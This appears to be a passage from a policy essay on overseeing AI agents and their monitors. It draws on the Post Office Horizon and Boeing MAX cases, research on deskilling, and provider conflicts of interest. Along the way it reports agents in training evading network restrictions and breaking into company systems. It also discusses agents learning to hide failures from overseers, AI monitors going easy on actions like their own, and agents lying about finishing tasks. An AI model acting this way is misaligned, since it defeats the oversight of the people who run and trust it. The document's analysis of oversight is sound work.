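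The Post Office had limited access to the audit record. According to a letter from its lawyers, BSFf, to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, the contract allowed 720 requests a year, and each further request cost £225. A witness at the inquiry gave the same limit, and a figure of 250 for litigation. When a branch's accounts didn't balance, the Post Office did not consult the full record before deciding what to do. It normally relied on management data, a less complete account held in other systems.

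In October 2012, the management data indicated that the postmaster in Lepton, a village in northern England, had reversed a customer's £76.09 telephone bill payment. The Post Office charged the branch for it and the postmaster paid, but he denied reversing anything and brought in a forensic accountant. A Fujitsu engineer then checked the audit record and found that the postmaster was right. Few people would hire a forensic accountant over £76, and without one the Post Office would have kept the money.

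Fujitsu staff could insert transactions into a branch's accounts without the postmaster's knowledge. The Post Office may have known no more about this than the postmasters did. When 555 claimants sued the Post Office, Fujitsu witnesses at first denied that staff could do this, then conceded it shortly before the 2019 trial, after a former Fujitsu engineer had described doing it. By then the Post Office had made misleading public statements about it.

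Missing access therefore played a part, but it can't explain why the Post Office ignored a record it could have bought for £225 when someone's liberty was at stake. The Post Office's own conflicts of interest are a better explanation. It wanted to recover the missing money, and admitting faults would have cast doubt on every past case. Computer Weekly reports that the team pursuing postmasters had incentives to do so, and that the accused had to prove the computer wrong without the data they needed. Postmasters began complaining almost as soon as Horizon arrived, and the Post Office kept denying the problem even after members of Parliament took up their cause.

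The inquiry has not yet settled how far a lack of skill contributed. It found that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew "or, at the very least, should have known" that the original system could produce false figures. A lack of skill might explain only the cases of those who should have known but did not. The supporting evidence will come in later volumes. Williams (2026), the inquiry chair, wrote in his July 8 statement, *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, that the remaining five were still "some months away". Police said at the end of November that their investigation was focusing on 15 suspects, according to headlines collected in NewsNow's *Horizon Scandal News*.

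The Post Office has found it hard to leave Fujitsu. Minutes of an executive meeting in January 2017 record that it did "not hold the power" in negotiations. In December 2024, it extended the Horizon contract for a year at a cost of £40 million, as Computer Weekly reported. Computer Weekly's *Post Office delays signing Horizon software replacement contract* (2026) reported that part of the deal to replace the system was still unsigned in June. When the Post Office requests audit data, it now has to state on Fujitsu's *Audit Record Query (ARQ) Request Form* whether it wants the data to investigate or take action against a postmaster or branch worker.

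Better access would have helped both public bodies, but different people needed it. At the FAA, engineers needed to see the changes to MCAS. The Post Office could already get the best evidence but seldom did, so the people who most needed access were the postmasters, who had a strong reason to look.

### What comparative studies of outsourcing found

Patrick Dunleavy, Helen Margetts and colleagues compared government IT in seven countries in *Digital Era Governance* (2006). Projects tended to go worse where large contractors had more power over the governments that hired them. The UK, where a few suppliers dominated the market, did particularly badly. This fits the Post Office's experience, but seven countries are too few to establish the cause. A government with weak IT staff might both run poor projects and need a dominant contractor.

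Reviews of outsourcing as a whole are more encouraging. According to *Public sector outsourcing*, a review from the labor economics institute IZA, private provision usually costs less, but its effect on quality depends on the service. A private supplier gains from cutting costs but has little reason to improve quality that the contract does not specify. Results tend to be good for garbage collection and road maintenance, where the buyer can easily see whether the supplier did the job. For prisons and job placement, where contracts are harder to write, the evidence on balance favors public provision, though some outsourced services of this kind have also succeeded.

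British hospital reforms illustrate the mechanism, although they mostly involved competition between public hospitals. In the 1990s, hospitals competed for contracts on price, volume and quality. Where competition was stronger, costs and waiting times fell, but the aspects of quality that buyers could not observe got worse. In the 2000s, the government fixed prices and let patients choose among hospitals. Hospitals facing more competition then improved their quality without raising costs.

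London's buses are a clearer success for outsourcing. The city put routes out to bid in small, transparent auctions, while French cities used larger and less transparent ones. Operating costs started at the same level and ended up much lower in London. London's transport authority still planned the routes and set the fares. It also measured how reliably the operators ran their buses, which it could do partly because anyone at a bus stop can tell that a bus is late.

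Outsourcing is too common for most of it to end in disaster. In 2017, it made up an average of 42% of the cost of publicly provided goods and services in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Inquiry reports cover a very unrepresentative sample of contracts, because governments do not hold public inquiries into contracts that go well. Investigators also work backward from the harm to find warnings that people ignored, but similar warnings on other projects may not have been followed by harm.

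The FAA had delegated work to manufacturers for decades, and even a critical audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General began by noting the agency's historically excellent safety record. To show that delegation made flying more dangerous, researchers would need to compare delegated approvals with similar ones that the FAA handled alone. Detailed accounts of two failures don't provide that comparison, but they do show how a buyer can miss a supplier's mistakes while every procedure appears to be working.

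### What carries over to AI agents

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that organizations give away control over AI one delegation at a time, until nobody is in a position to refuse. The argument resembles those in the hollow-state literature. The paper says people have control only if they can notice serious trouble, contest the decision behind it, halt the system and undo what it did, and would face consequences for failing to act. This is a proposal, and the paper does not test whether organizations with such people have fewer failures. Still, the FAA delegated approval of MCAS back to Boeing much as the paper describes.

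Boeing's power to decide which changes mattered is the part of the case that applies most directly to AI agents. If a provider updates the model behind an agent and calls the update minor, an organization that reruns its tests only after major updates is relying on the provider's judgment, as the FAA relied on Boeing's. The Lepton dispute is equally relevant to an organization that reads a monitor's summary and never compares it with the raw log.

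Buyers of AI oversight can have conflicts of interest too. A manager who has promised large savings from agents has little reason to look for harm that the monitor missed. Customers can easily see a monitor's price, speed and number of false alarms, but not its miss rate. The findings on outsourced quality suggest that competition between sellers may therefore improve the first three but not the miss rate, which matters most, unless customers find a way to measure it.

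A provider can also miss problems with its own agents, even though it knows more about them than its customers do. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount how, between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal training and evaluations got around network restrictions and broke into parts of the company's own systems and those of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI's engineers, who had far more access than any customer would, noticed some unauthorized traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

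Other features of the two public cases, such as their slow pace, apply less well to AI agents. The first MAX crash came 17 months after the aircraft entered passenger service, and postmasters complained for about 20 years before they won in court. The model behind an agent may change several times in a year, so evidence that a check works goes out of date much sooner. But an agent that does thousands of tasks a day also produces examples quickly, so staff who look for mistakes don't have to wait years to find them.

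Records of an AI agent's actions are also much easier to keep than the Post Office's records were. The Post Office had to ask Fujitsu for each extract and pay for any beyond its yearly allowance. A company that runs agents in its own systems can copy each action to its own storage as it happens, usually at little cost. If a customer or employee disputes what an agent did, the company can give them the relevant part. The copy is useful only if the company started making it before the dispute and someone on staff can read it, and it won't include anything the provider withholds.

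An AI monitor is also easier to test than Boeing's delegates were. A company can give its monitor cases with planted problems at almost no risk, and it can often run the same cases through another provider's model. The FAA could not deliberately risk a crash to see whether the delegates would notice the MAX's flaw, and it had no equivalent aircraft from another manufacturer to compare.

Customers of AI providers have less power over their supplier than either public body had. The FAA could order Boeing to hand over documents and could ground its aircraft. The Post Office was a very large customer with a contractual right to the audit record. An ordinary company has no legal power over its model provider and may be too small to negotiate special terms. Unless its contract gives it the logs, notice of model changes and permission to test the monitor, it depends on the provider's goodwill for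 them.

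## Recognizing how, and how fast, oversight skill is lost

A contract can give a company its agents' logs, but the company still needs someone who can read them. A company that has skilled reviewers when it buys a monitor can lose that skill if staff fall out of practice, experts leave, or new employees never learn the work. It may eventually be unable to judge the next product a seller offers.

### Four routes of loss

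Suppose the invented insurer's supervisors used to read a sample of all the claims its agents handled. They learned what an ordinary claim looked like, which helped them notice odd ones. After the insurer bought its monitor, they read only the claims it flagged. They were as busy as before, but most of the flagged claims were false alarms, and they never saw the claims the monitor passed. They also saw the monitor's score before they opened each file, so they got less practice at forming their own judgments.

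If an experienced supervisor then resigns, the dashboard looks the same, and a manager who wants to save money may leave the post empty. Colleagues find out what the supervisor knew only when a case requires it. Overwork makes this worse because nobody has time to train a successor. In *Testimony of William G. Resh, Ph.D* (2025), Resh, who studies public administration, told Congress that US federal contract managers each oversee more than 300 contracts a year, over twice as many as in the early 2000s. He also warned that agencies risk losing people to private employers, since federal staff earn about 22% less on average than their private-sector counterparts.

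An organization can also lose oversight skill because new employees never develop it. Beginners in claims work used to learn on simple files, which the agents now handle. The disputed and unusual files left for people are hard to learn from. Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, cite research by the psychologist Harlow suggesting that if learners stop practicing one type of problem before they have mastered it, little of what they learned carries over to the next type. An employer can easily miss this loss because no individual gets worse at the job; the people who could do the work retire, and their replacements never learned to do it.

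Cohen and Levinthal, writing about innovation, defined a firm's absorptive capacity as its ability to recognize the value of new outside information, take it in and put it to commercial use. They argued that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows about related matters, and that firms often acquire it as a by-product of doing the work themselves. They gave the example of students who learned the programming language LISP much more effectively if they already knew another language, Pascal. Similarly, a supervisor who has investigated missed fraud knows to ask a seller which kinds of fraud its test cases included, while a colleague who has only read the dashboard may not think to ask.

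An organization in this position may struggle to recover. Cohen and Levinthal argue that a firm that invests too little in a field early on may never develop ability in it. They also doubt that one expert is enough, since colleagues need to know enough to understand the expert. If the insurer hires a single AI specialist to vet products, someone in claims still has to explain which errors matter.

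*The impact of outsourcing new technologies on integrative capabilities and performance* (Weigelt, 2009) offers some support for this theory. It used a survey and archival records to compare banks by how much they relied on outside suppliers when they adopted the internet. Banks that outsourced more performed worse in the market, but the difference was smaller for banks with experience of related technology, as Cohen and Levinthal's theory would predict. Weigelt explains the result by arguing that outsourcing deprives a firm of learning by doing, of its own investment and of know-how that is hard to write down. But market performance is an indirect measure of skill, and the study did not test whether banks that outsourced were worse at catching their suppliers' mistakes. Banks that already had weak technical staff may also have had more reason to outsource.

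### How much skill remains after a year

Researchers who study production have a simple model of organizational forgetting. They treat an organization's experience as a stock that shrinks a little each month and grows with practice:

*skill next month = (r × skill this month) + what this month's practice adds*

The retention rate, *r*, is the fraction of its skill that an organization keeps from one month to the next. If *r* is 1, the organization forgets nothing, and work done ten years ago counts as much as work done last month. If *r* is below 1, skill falls whenever practice adds less than the organization forgets. After a year without practice, the fraction left is *r*¹².

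In *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990) found that knowledge gained through production faded quickly. They estimated that American shipyards in the Second World War retained about 75% of it from one month to the next. At that rate, a yard that stopped work for a year would restart with about 3% of the knowledge it had when it stopped.

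Benkard, in *Learning and Forgetting*, put the figure much higher for Lockheed's L-1011 airliner, at 0.96 a month, which would leave 61% of the experience after a year. Lockheed built 250 L-1011s between 1970 and 1984. By the 112th, the labor needed for each plane had fallen to about a sixth of what the first one took. It then rose again, which an ordinary learning curve cannot explain. Output had swung between 4 and 42 planes a year, and Benkard argues that the company lost experience through layoffs and turnover when production slowed. Adding forgetting to the model cut its squared error by more than three-quarters.

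Benkard estimated that doubling a manufacturer's experience cut the labor for each plane by 35% to 40%. By the same formula, a manufacturer that lost 39% of its experience during a year's pause would need roughly 36% to 43% more labor for the next plane. That is a large increase, but the manufacturer would still need much less labor than if it were starting from nothing.

Later work casts doubt on the more alarming estimate. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, re-examined the wartime shipyards using better data from the US National Archives and accounted for changes in what the yards built. The new estimates of forgetting were much smaller and "may well be zero". *Learning and Knowledge Depreciation in Professional Services* found virtually no loss of knowledge in seven years of project records from an architectural engineering firm. Estimates of how much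 an organization retains after a year without practice therefore range from almost nothing to almost everything.

There are several reasons not to apply these rates directly to the oversight of AI agents. At Lockheed, a union agreement let workers move into vacancies and let senior workers displace junior ones during layoffs, so one opening could affect as many as ten positions. Benkard's estimate includes the effects of this reshuffling and cannot separate them from individual forgetting. An oversight team may have only three people, so one resignation can remove a third of its skill.

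Factory workers also learn more reliably from practice than reviewers do, because they usually find out when they fit a part badly. A reviewer who clears a harmful action may never hear about it, and so could process a thousand flags a month and learn very little. The last term in the formula would then be close to zero.

Agents also change faster than airliners do. Benkard estimated that only about 70% of production tasks overlapped between two versions of the L-1011, even though Lockheed built them in the same plants. Nobody has a comparable figure for agents, but a reviewer who remembers everything about last year's model may still misjudge this year's.

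Some oversight skills may fade faster than others. *Forgetting and the Learning Curve* reports a laboratory experiment in which paid volunteers learned to assemble and take apart a mechanical device and came back up to 114 days later. Results from 31 people suggest that forgetting may be negligible for continuous control tasks, such as riding a bicycle, but considerable for procedures. Retrieving a raw log and revoking an agent's access are procedures, but judging whether a payment looks suspicious is harder to classify.

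The model is most useful when practice shrinks rather than stops. Suppose a team's skill stands at 100, its monthly retention rate is 0.96, and practice adds four points a month, enough to replace what the team forgets. A monitor then takes over nine-tenths of the practice. Skill falls to about 65 after one year and 44 after two, and settles at 10. More than half the loss comes after the first year, when managers may already have judged the purchase a success.

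### Doctors who used AI and then worked without it

Some of the best evidence on how individuals lose skill comes from hospitals. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI can flag suspected growths as the doctor works. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how doctors who regularly used AI performed without it.

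The study covered four centers in Poland between September 2021 and March 2022, Reiss reports in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors' tumor detection skills, study finds*. The centers began using AI routinely in late 2021 but still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared 795 unaided examinations before the change with 648 after it. The share of these examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, HMP Global Learning Network reports. The 95% confidence interval for this six-point drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so the true effect could be small or large. The odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

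The AI may not have caused the drop. The study had no comparison group of centers working without AI over the same months, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, gives this as a reason for caution in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). Workload may have contributed, since colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 and busier doctors may have been more tired or hurried. Doctors also found adenomas in only 25.3% of the examinations they did with AI, a smaller share than in their unaided examinations before AI was introduced. Lost skill alone would not easily explain that, unless the AI was of little help.

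Even if AI was responsible, the experienced doctors may have become less careful over about three months, rather than less skilled, because they were used to the software pointing things out. Romańczyk suspects that overreliance on AI was partly to blame (Fortune, 2025). A careless habit might disappear after a few weeks of unaided work, but restoring lost skill would take retraining. A replication could tell the two apart by continuing to test doctors after they stopped using AI, and it should include centers that never adopted it.

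Reviewers of AI agents have a harder job in one respect, because they get less practice at recognizing what they are looking for. These doctors found an adenoma in roughly one patient in four, while only one task in 2,000 at the invented insurer contains a seriously harmful action.

### The argument that oversight degrades the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that supervising an agent wears away the abilities needed to supervise it.

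An agent can take too many courses of action for anyone to test them all beforehand, so a person has to watch it work. That person faces a rapid stream of plans, tool calls and results, along with frequent requests for approval. After enough routine requests, people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The agent also does the work that used to keep their knowledge fresh. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is for the rare moment when it fails.

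Mitchell and colleagues add that the problem could reinforce itself. AI companies can use a user's approval in training as a sign that an agent did well. If tired people approve whatever sounds fluent and confident, training will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, and people will then scrutinize the agent even less. An agent that could predict what its overseer would not inspect might also learn to hide failures there.

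The paper reviews existing research and contains no new data. It cites a study in which experienced software developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. It also cites early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, and developers' own accounts of how tedious it is to supervise coding agents. These examples are good evidence that people take shortcuts and lose concentration, but none of them measures whether people who oversee agents get worse at it over months or years. The feedback loop is also an inference, and the paper calls it "potential".

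The slogan also combines problems that call for different remedies. A tired reviewer may need only a break or a shorter shift, while one who has lost knowledge of the work needs to practice it. Doing a job and reviewing it are also different skills. A supervisor who reads agents' logs all day may forget how to settle a claim but become very good at reading logs, if someone points out the mistakes. Whether that supervisor can still oversee the agent depends on how much oversight relies on firsthand experience of claims.

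Mitchell and colleagues respond to the view that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorize as it carries out a long plan. They also expect agents to improve faster than people can adjust. The distinction between agents and search engines is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the harm will last. Much of their evidence for lasting harm consists of self-reports and studies of other tasks, so adaptation remains possible.

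According to the paper, better explanations and logs would solve only part of the problem, because explanations can be wrong or make people trust a system too readily, and no display can fix a badly organized job. This is its most convincing reply to people who think better explanations and logs are enough. The insurer's supervisors would disagree about a broker's email however clearly the monitor presented it, because the insurer had no rule on the matter. Organizations may also resist the remedies. The paper cites early evidence that users dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance.

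The last view is that well-aligned agents, which reliably do what people intend, will need little oversight. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated such reliability, and that training on human preferences works poorly if the people giving feedback have stopped paying attention. A buyer need not settle this debate about future systems, because it has to oversee the agents it runs today.

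### Signs that show early

An organization can look for signs that oversight skill is declining before a serious incident reveals it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking how long reviews take, how often reviewers disagree with the agent, and whether they ask for more information when the stakes rise. The table adapts these measures to a purchased monitor and adds signs for the other ways skill is lost. Each sign can have an innocent explanation, so it is a reason to investigate rather than proof of decline.

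| Early sign | What may be happening | What to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers never overturn the monitor | They are deferring to its score | The monitor may be right about these cases |
| Reviewers cannot explain a flag without citing the score | They are not forming their own view | The record may lack the documents they need |
| Reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same | Their attention is fading | A clearer display may save time |
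| Complicated tasks take no longer to review than simple ones | They are skimming | Staff may have split the complicated tasks into smaller parts |
| Nobody opens the raw log, even for a large payment | They have stopped looking for evidence | Access may be too slow or difficult |
| Every hard question goes to the same person | Knowledge will leave with that person | The person may be training others |
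| Recent hires have never judged a case without the monitor | They are not learning the work | They may have learned it in an earlier job |
| The team copies its requirements from a seller's brochure | It can no longer judge what it buys | It may have checked them against its own cases |

Agreement rates between reviewers and the monitor can mislead managers. Of every 1,000 tasks that the insurer's monitor flags, 960 are harmless. A reviewer who cleared all 1,000 without reading them would be right 96% of the time but would let all 40 harmful ones through. Because this reviewer would overturn every flag, managers might mistake the carelessness for healthy independence. They can use seeded cases to tell such a reviewer from a careful one.

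Mitchell and colleagues warn that tracking reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data to judge people's performance. Tracking can also produce misleading data, because staff who know that short reviews count against them can leave a file open while they do something else. An organization will probably learn more if it looks at results for the whole team and tells staff why it is collecting them.

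None of these studies measured skill loss in organizations that buy monitoring for AI agents. The evidence comes from shipyards, an aircraft factory, an engineering firm, banks, hospitals and people using other kinds of AI. Mitchell and colleagues call for research on how skills decline in different workplaces.

A company about to introduce a monitor can collect some of the missing evidence itself. Before the monitor arrives, it can give all its reviewers the same set of old cases, without monitor scores, and record their verdicts, their reasons and the time they take. It can then introduce the monitor one team at a time and test everyone again every few months with fresh cases of similar difficulty. The teams still waiting for the monitor serve as the comparison group that the Polish study lacked. The results from one company would be rough, but they would concern its own reviewers and agents.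 If reviewers' test scores fall, the company can try regular practice without the monitor and use the next round of tests to see whether it helped.

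## Judging the provider's conflict of interest

Even reviewers who stay skilled rely mostly on what the provider's tools show them. How much they can trust those tools depends partly on what the provider gains or loses when a tool reports a fault in the provider's own model.

### What reporting a fault costs the provider

Suppose the hypothetical insurer's monitor reports that the agent has started accepting any broker's email as proof of cover. The insurer might take the agent off payments or try a rival's model, and the provider would lose sales either way. But the insurer might instead give the agent more work because it has seen the monitor catch such errors. A provider that charges for monitoring also needs its monitor to find some problems.

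Liability also gives the provider reasons both to report faults and to keep quiet about them. The revised EU Product Liability Directive covers software, and people harmed by a defective product do not have to show that its maker was negligent. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, point out that claimants still have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. A report from the provider's own monitor might be their best proof, which gives the provider a reason not to produce one. But a provider that knows about a fault and keeps quiet may look much worse in court later.

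The effect on reputation depends on who else could find the fault. The provider does better to announce a fault first if customers would soon notice it anyway, but it risks little by staying silent about one that only it could ever notice.

A provider that wants to improve its product has a strong reason to look for faults, since its engineers need to know how the model fails. It has less reason to tell customers about them, because it can fix a flaw in the next version without informing anyone who used the last one.

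In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues see a conflict of interest whenever AI companies develop, run or interpret tests of their own models. They argue that how much this matters depends partly on how serious the risk is and whether an outsider can verify the result. They also accept that private companies hold much of the necessary expertise and data.

The provider's conflict of interest depends on the kind of problem being monitored as well as on the provider. Catching a fraudster's hidden instruction in an invoice makes the provider look good because the attack came from outside, whereas catching the agent lying about having finished a task exposes a flaw in the model that may take months to fix. The same monitor could therefore be excellent at finding attacks and weak at detecting the agent's lies.

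### False reports and quieter choices

A provider that knowingly issues a false report, such as a log with a harmful action deleted, risks being exposed by a single employee or an independent copy of the log. It can get much of the same benefit without lying, by choosing what to test, where to set thresholds and what to display.

Suppose the provider raises the threshold of the invented insurer's monitor. It then flags 400 tasks a month instead of 1,000, and catches 30 of the 50 harmful ones instead of 40. Staff spend 33 hours a month on reviews instead of 83, and the share of flagged tasks that prove harmful rises from 4% to 7.5%. The monitor also misses 20 harmful tasks instead of 10, but the insurer cannot see this, so the change looks like an improvement.

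This can happen without anyone at the provider intending it. Customers complain mostly about false alarms, so conscientious engineers will tend to respond by raising the alert threshold. Test cases can similarly drift toward attacks the model already resists. An AI monitor may also be less likely to flag actions like its own, even if the provider doesn't want that.

Bond ratings can mislead buyers through selection, even if every rating is an agency's sincere opinion. A company that issues a bond usually pays an agency to rate how likely it is to repay. *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?* finds that new bonds are more likely to carry ratings from agencies that lean in the issuer's favor, and that issuers often delay less favorable ratings until after the sale. The practice was strongest for complex bonds that are harder to rate. Buyers partly saw through it and demanded higher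 yields on bonds with inflated ratings.

An organization that holds its own copy of the raw log can use it to catch a false entry, but not to identify a test that nobody ran.

### A model of the provider and its customer

Burnat and Davidson model the conflict as a game between a provider and a customer. The provider moves first, choosing how easy its product is to audit and how much to do to prevent harm. The customer buys the product if it meets a minimum standard of auditability, then chooses how closely to monitor it. Harm either happens or does not, and a regulator penalizes the provider if someone has usable evidence.

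| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the published example |
|---|---|---|
| θ | Chance of harm if the provider does nothing to prevent it | 0.6 |
| *e* | The provider's reduction of that chance | The provider chooses |
| *t* | Auditability, or how easily others can check the product | The provider chooses, with a minimum of 0.2 |
| *m* | The customer's monitoring | The customer chooses |
| *k* | How costly monitoring is for the customer | 1 |
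| *s* | The cost of switching provider (lock-in) | 9 or 1 |
| Δ | The provider's extra exposure to penalties from an independent audit | 0 or 1 |

The chance of harm is θ − *e*. The chance that someone obtains usable evidence is

*p* = 1 − exp(−*t* − *m*)

where exp(*x*) means 2.718 raised to the power *x*. Evidence becomes more likely with auditability and monitoring, but never certain. The full model has further constants, for such things as the size of the penalty. The example sets them all to 1, so the equations here leave them out.

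The provider wants to make the sale and keep this total low:

*t*²/2 + *e*²/2 + (θ − *e*)(*p* + Δ)

The terms are the cost of auditability, the cost of preventing harm and the expected penalty. Once it has bought the product, the customer wants to keep a different total low:

*km*²/2 + (θ − *e*)(1 − *p*/(1 + *s*))

The terms here are the cost of monitoring and the harm the customer bears itself. A customer with evidence can recover some of its loss, for example by demanding compensation or threatening to leave. Dividing by 1 + *s* reduces that recovery, because a threat to leave has little effect when leaving is expensive.

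The provider never goes beyond the minimum auditability of 0.2, since anything more costs money and makes a penalty likelier. The other two choices then have to satisfy both of these equations:

*m* = (θ − *e*) × exp(−0.2 − *m*) / (*k*(1 + *s*))

*e* = 1 − exp(−0.2 − *m*)/(1 + *m*) + Δ, up to a maximum of θ

Lock-in makes evidence less useful to the customer, who therefore monitors less. The provider then faces less risk of a penalty and does less to prevent harm. The division by 1 + *m* in the second equation reflects a further incentive for the provider, which benefits when a safer product leads the customer to monitor less.

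With high lock-in (*s* = 9) and no independent audit (Δ = 0), the solution to the equations is *m* ≈ 0.030 and *e* ≈ 0.228. The second equation can be checked by computing 1 − exp(−0.230)/1.030, which is about 0.228. The chance of harm is 0.6 − 0.228, or 0.372. Society would do best with *e* at 0.6, which would prevent all the harm. Burnat and Davidson call this gap "proxy compliance" because the provider meets the visible requirement but does too little about the harm.

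| Setting | Customer's monitoring, *m* | Harm prevention, *e* | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| High lock-in, no independent audit | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Lower lock-in, no independent audit | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Lower lock-in and independent audit | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |

### How much rests on the model's assumptions

The last setting combines an audit with lower lock-in, but the audit alone would eliminate the harm. In this example, an audit strength (Δ) of 0.419 is enough, however expensive it is to switch, and the published setting uses 1. With lower lock-in alone, the equations still give an expected harm of about 0.21, even if switching costs nothing (*s* = 0).

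Under the audit, the customer stops its own monitoring because there is no harm left to find. That is sensible for a customer that plays only once and whose skill never fades. A real organization that stopped monitoring would get worse at it, but the model has no later round in which this could matter.

The equations allow a rough test. They contain *k*, the cost of monitoring, and 1 + *s* only as a product, so a higher monitoring cost has exactly the same effect as lock-in. If the customer's staff lose their skill while the auditor does the work, and monitoring becomes five times as costly for them, expected harm after the audit ends would be 0.37 rather than the 0.27 expected had they kept their skill, even though switching is still easy. Conversely, a heavily locked-in customer that learned to monitor at a fifth of the cost would reduce expected harm from 0.37 to 0.27, as much as the published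 reduction in lock-in does.

The model also undervalues in-house monitoring by assuming that it only produces evidence after the fact, whereas a real monitor can block a payment before it leaves the bank. The audit in the model costs the provider and customer nothing. Burnat and Davidson acknowledge that a ceremonial audit, or one by an auditor that the provider has captured, would add little to Δ.

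Other assumptions make the situation look better than it is for many buyers. In the model, the customer does its own monitoring, but a customer that buys its monitor from the provider also gives the provider influence over *m*.

A provider may also have better motives than the model assumes. In the model, the provider's only reason to prevent harm is the penalty, because customers buy anything that meets the minimum auditability. Real providers also lose business when their agents cause damage, but Burnat and Davidson leave repeated dealings and reputation to later work. They describe their numbers as illustrative, so their example doesn't measure how large any of these effects are, though other industries provide some measurements.

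### Auditors chosen and paid by the plants they inspect

The clearest evidence comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential for pollution have had to submit a yearly emissions audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement over two years (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

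The researchers randomly assigned about half of the experiment's 473 plants to the new system. They assigned an auditor to each of these plants at random and paid all the auditors from a common pool, at a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900). Staff from engineering colleges revisited a random 20% of the audited sites, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants in the same places. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to these backchecks earned more.

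Under the old system, many auditors appear to have invented their figures. They reported that 7% of plants were over the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but backchecks showed that 59% were. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' particulate readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings falsely showed compliance. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one at a textile factory would cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors probably never took all the samples.

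The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at the plants where the researchers had assigned and paid them. The difference therefore came from the firms' incentives, not from honest firms joining the new system.

Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the economists' own research network, gives the reduction as 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the smaller fall in air pollution could have been chance. The dirtiest plants improved most, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. These penalties included cutting off water or electricity, which had happened to about a tenth of the plants at least once in the year before the study.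 Accurate reports probably changed the plants' behavior because the regulator could act on them.

Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much of the improvement came from random assignment, the common pool, the backchecks or the bonuses. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses had an effect of their own. There is also tentative evidence that backchecks helped, because at plants that still chose and paid their own auditors, audit firms reported more accurately if one of their clients had recently been backchecked. But the researchers argue that backchecks alone give auditors weak incentives as long as plants can hire a lenient one.

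In 2015, Gujarat began using software to assign auditors at random across the state, with plants paying a fixed price. India's national audit rules of 2025 also assign auditors at random and bar those with ties to the project, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. The rules leave fees to any later government guidelines and, as Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) notes, do not mention the conflict of interest that arises from how auditors get paid.

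A customer buying a provider's monitor is better placed than Gujarat's regulator because the customer pays for the monitor and usually wants the truth, whereas the factories paid for a clean report. But the customer is worse off in that the provider is checking its own product. No single customer can create a common pool or assign monitors at random, but it can run its own backchecks and refuse to renew a tool that does badly in them.

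### Ratings paid for by the companies they rate

Rating agencies are a better comparison for a large, established provider than small audit firms in Gujarat, because the agencies' business depends on investors' trust. Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors for its bond ratings until July 1974, when it began charging the companies that issued the bonds, as its rival Moody's had done four years earlier. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P's switch.

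When only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, in 1974, its ratings rose until the two no longer differed. They rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, and only for bonds where the conflict of interest was greater, such as those likely to bring in higher fees. Moody's did not change its business model that year, so comparing the two agencies helps rule out causes that affected the whole market. The effect was much smaller than the fabrication in Gujarat.

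Herpfer and Maturana (2025), in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, found the same kind of pressure in more recent loans whose interest rate rises if the borrower's credit rating falls. One $2.25 billion credit facility for Disney, for example, cost the same whether S&P rated the company A+ or A, but a fall to A− would have raised the annual interest by up to $225,000. An agency that considered only Disney's finances would ignore that increase.

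Agencies were less likely to downgrade a client when the downgrade would cost the client more. An increase of one standard deviation in that cost went with a 26% lower chance of a downgrade in a given quarter. The pattern was stronger for potentially more profitable clients. The study was not an experiment, but the pattern held within individual loans over time and when a crash in commodity prices made some companies' troubles too obvious to hide.

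S&P and Moody's had settled with the US government for inflating mortgage securities' ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, and had recommitted to quality. Herpfer and Maturana found no sign that the settlements weakened the pattern, so the penalties evidently did not remove the incentive.

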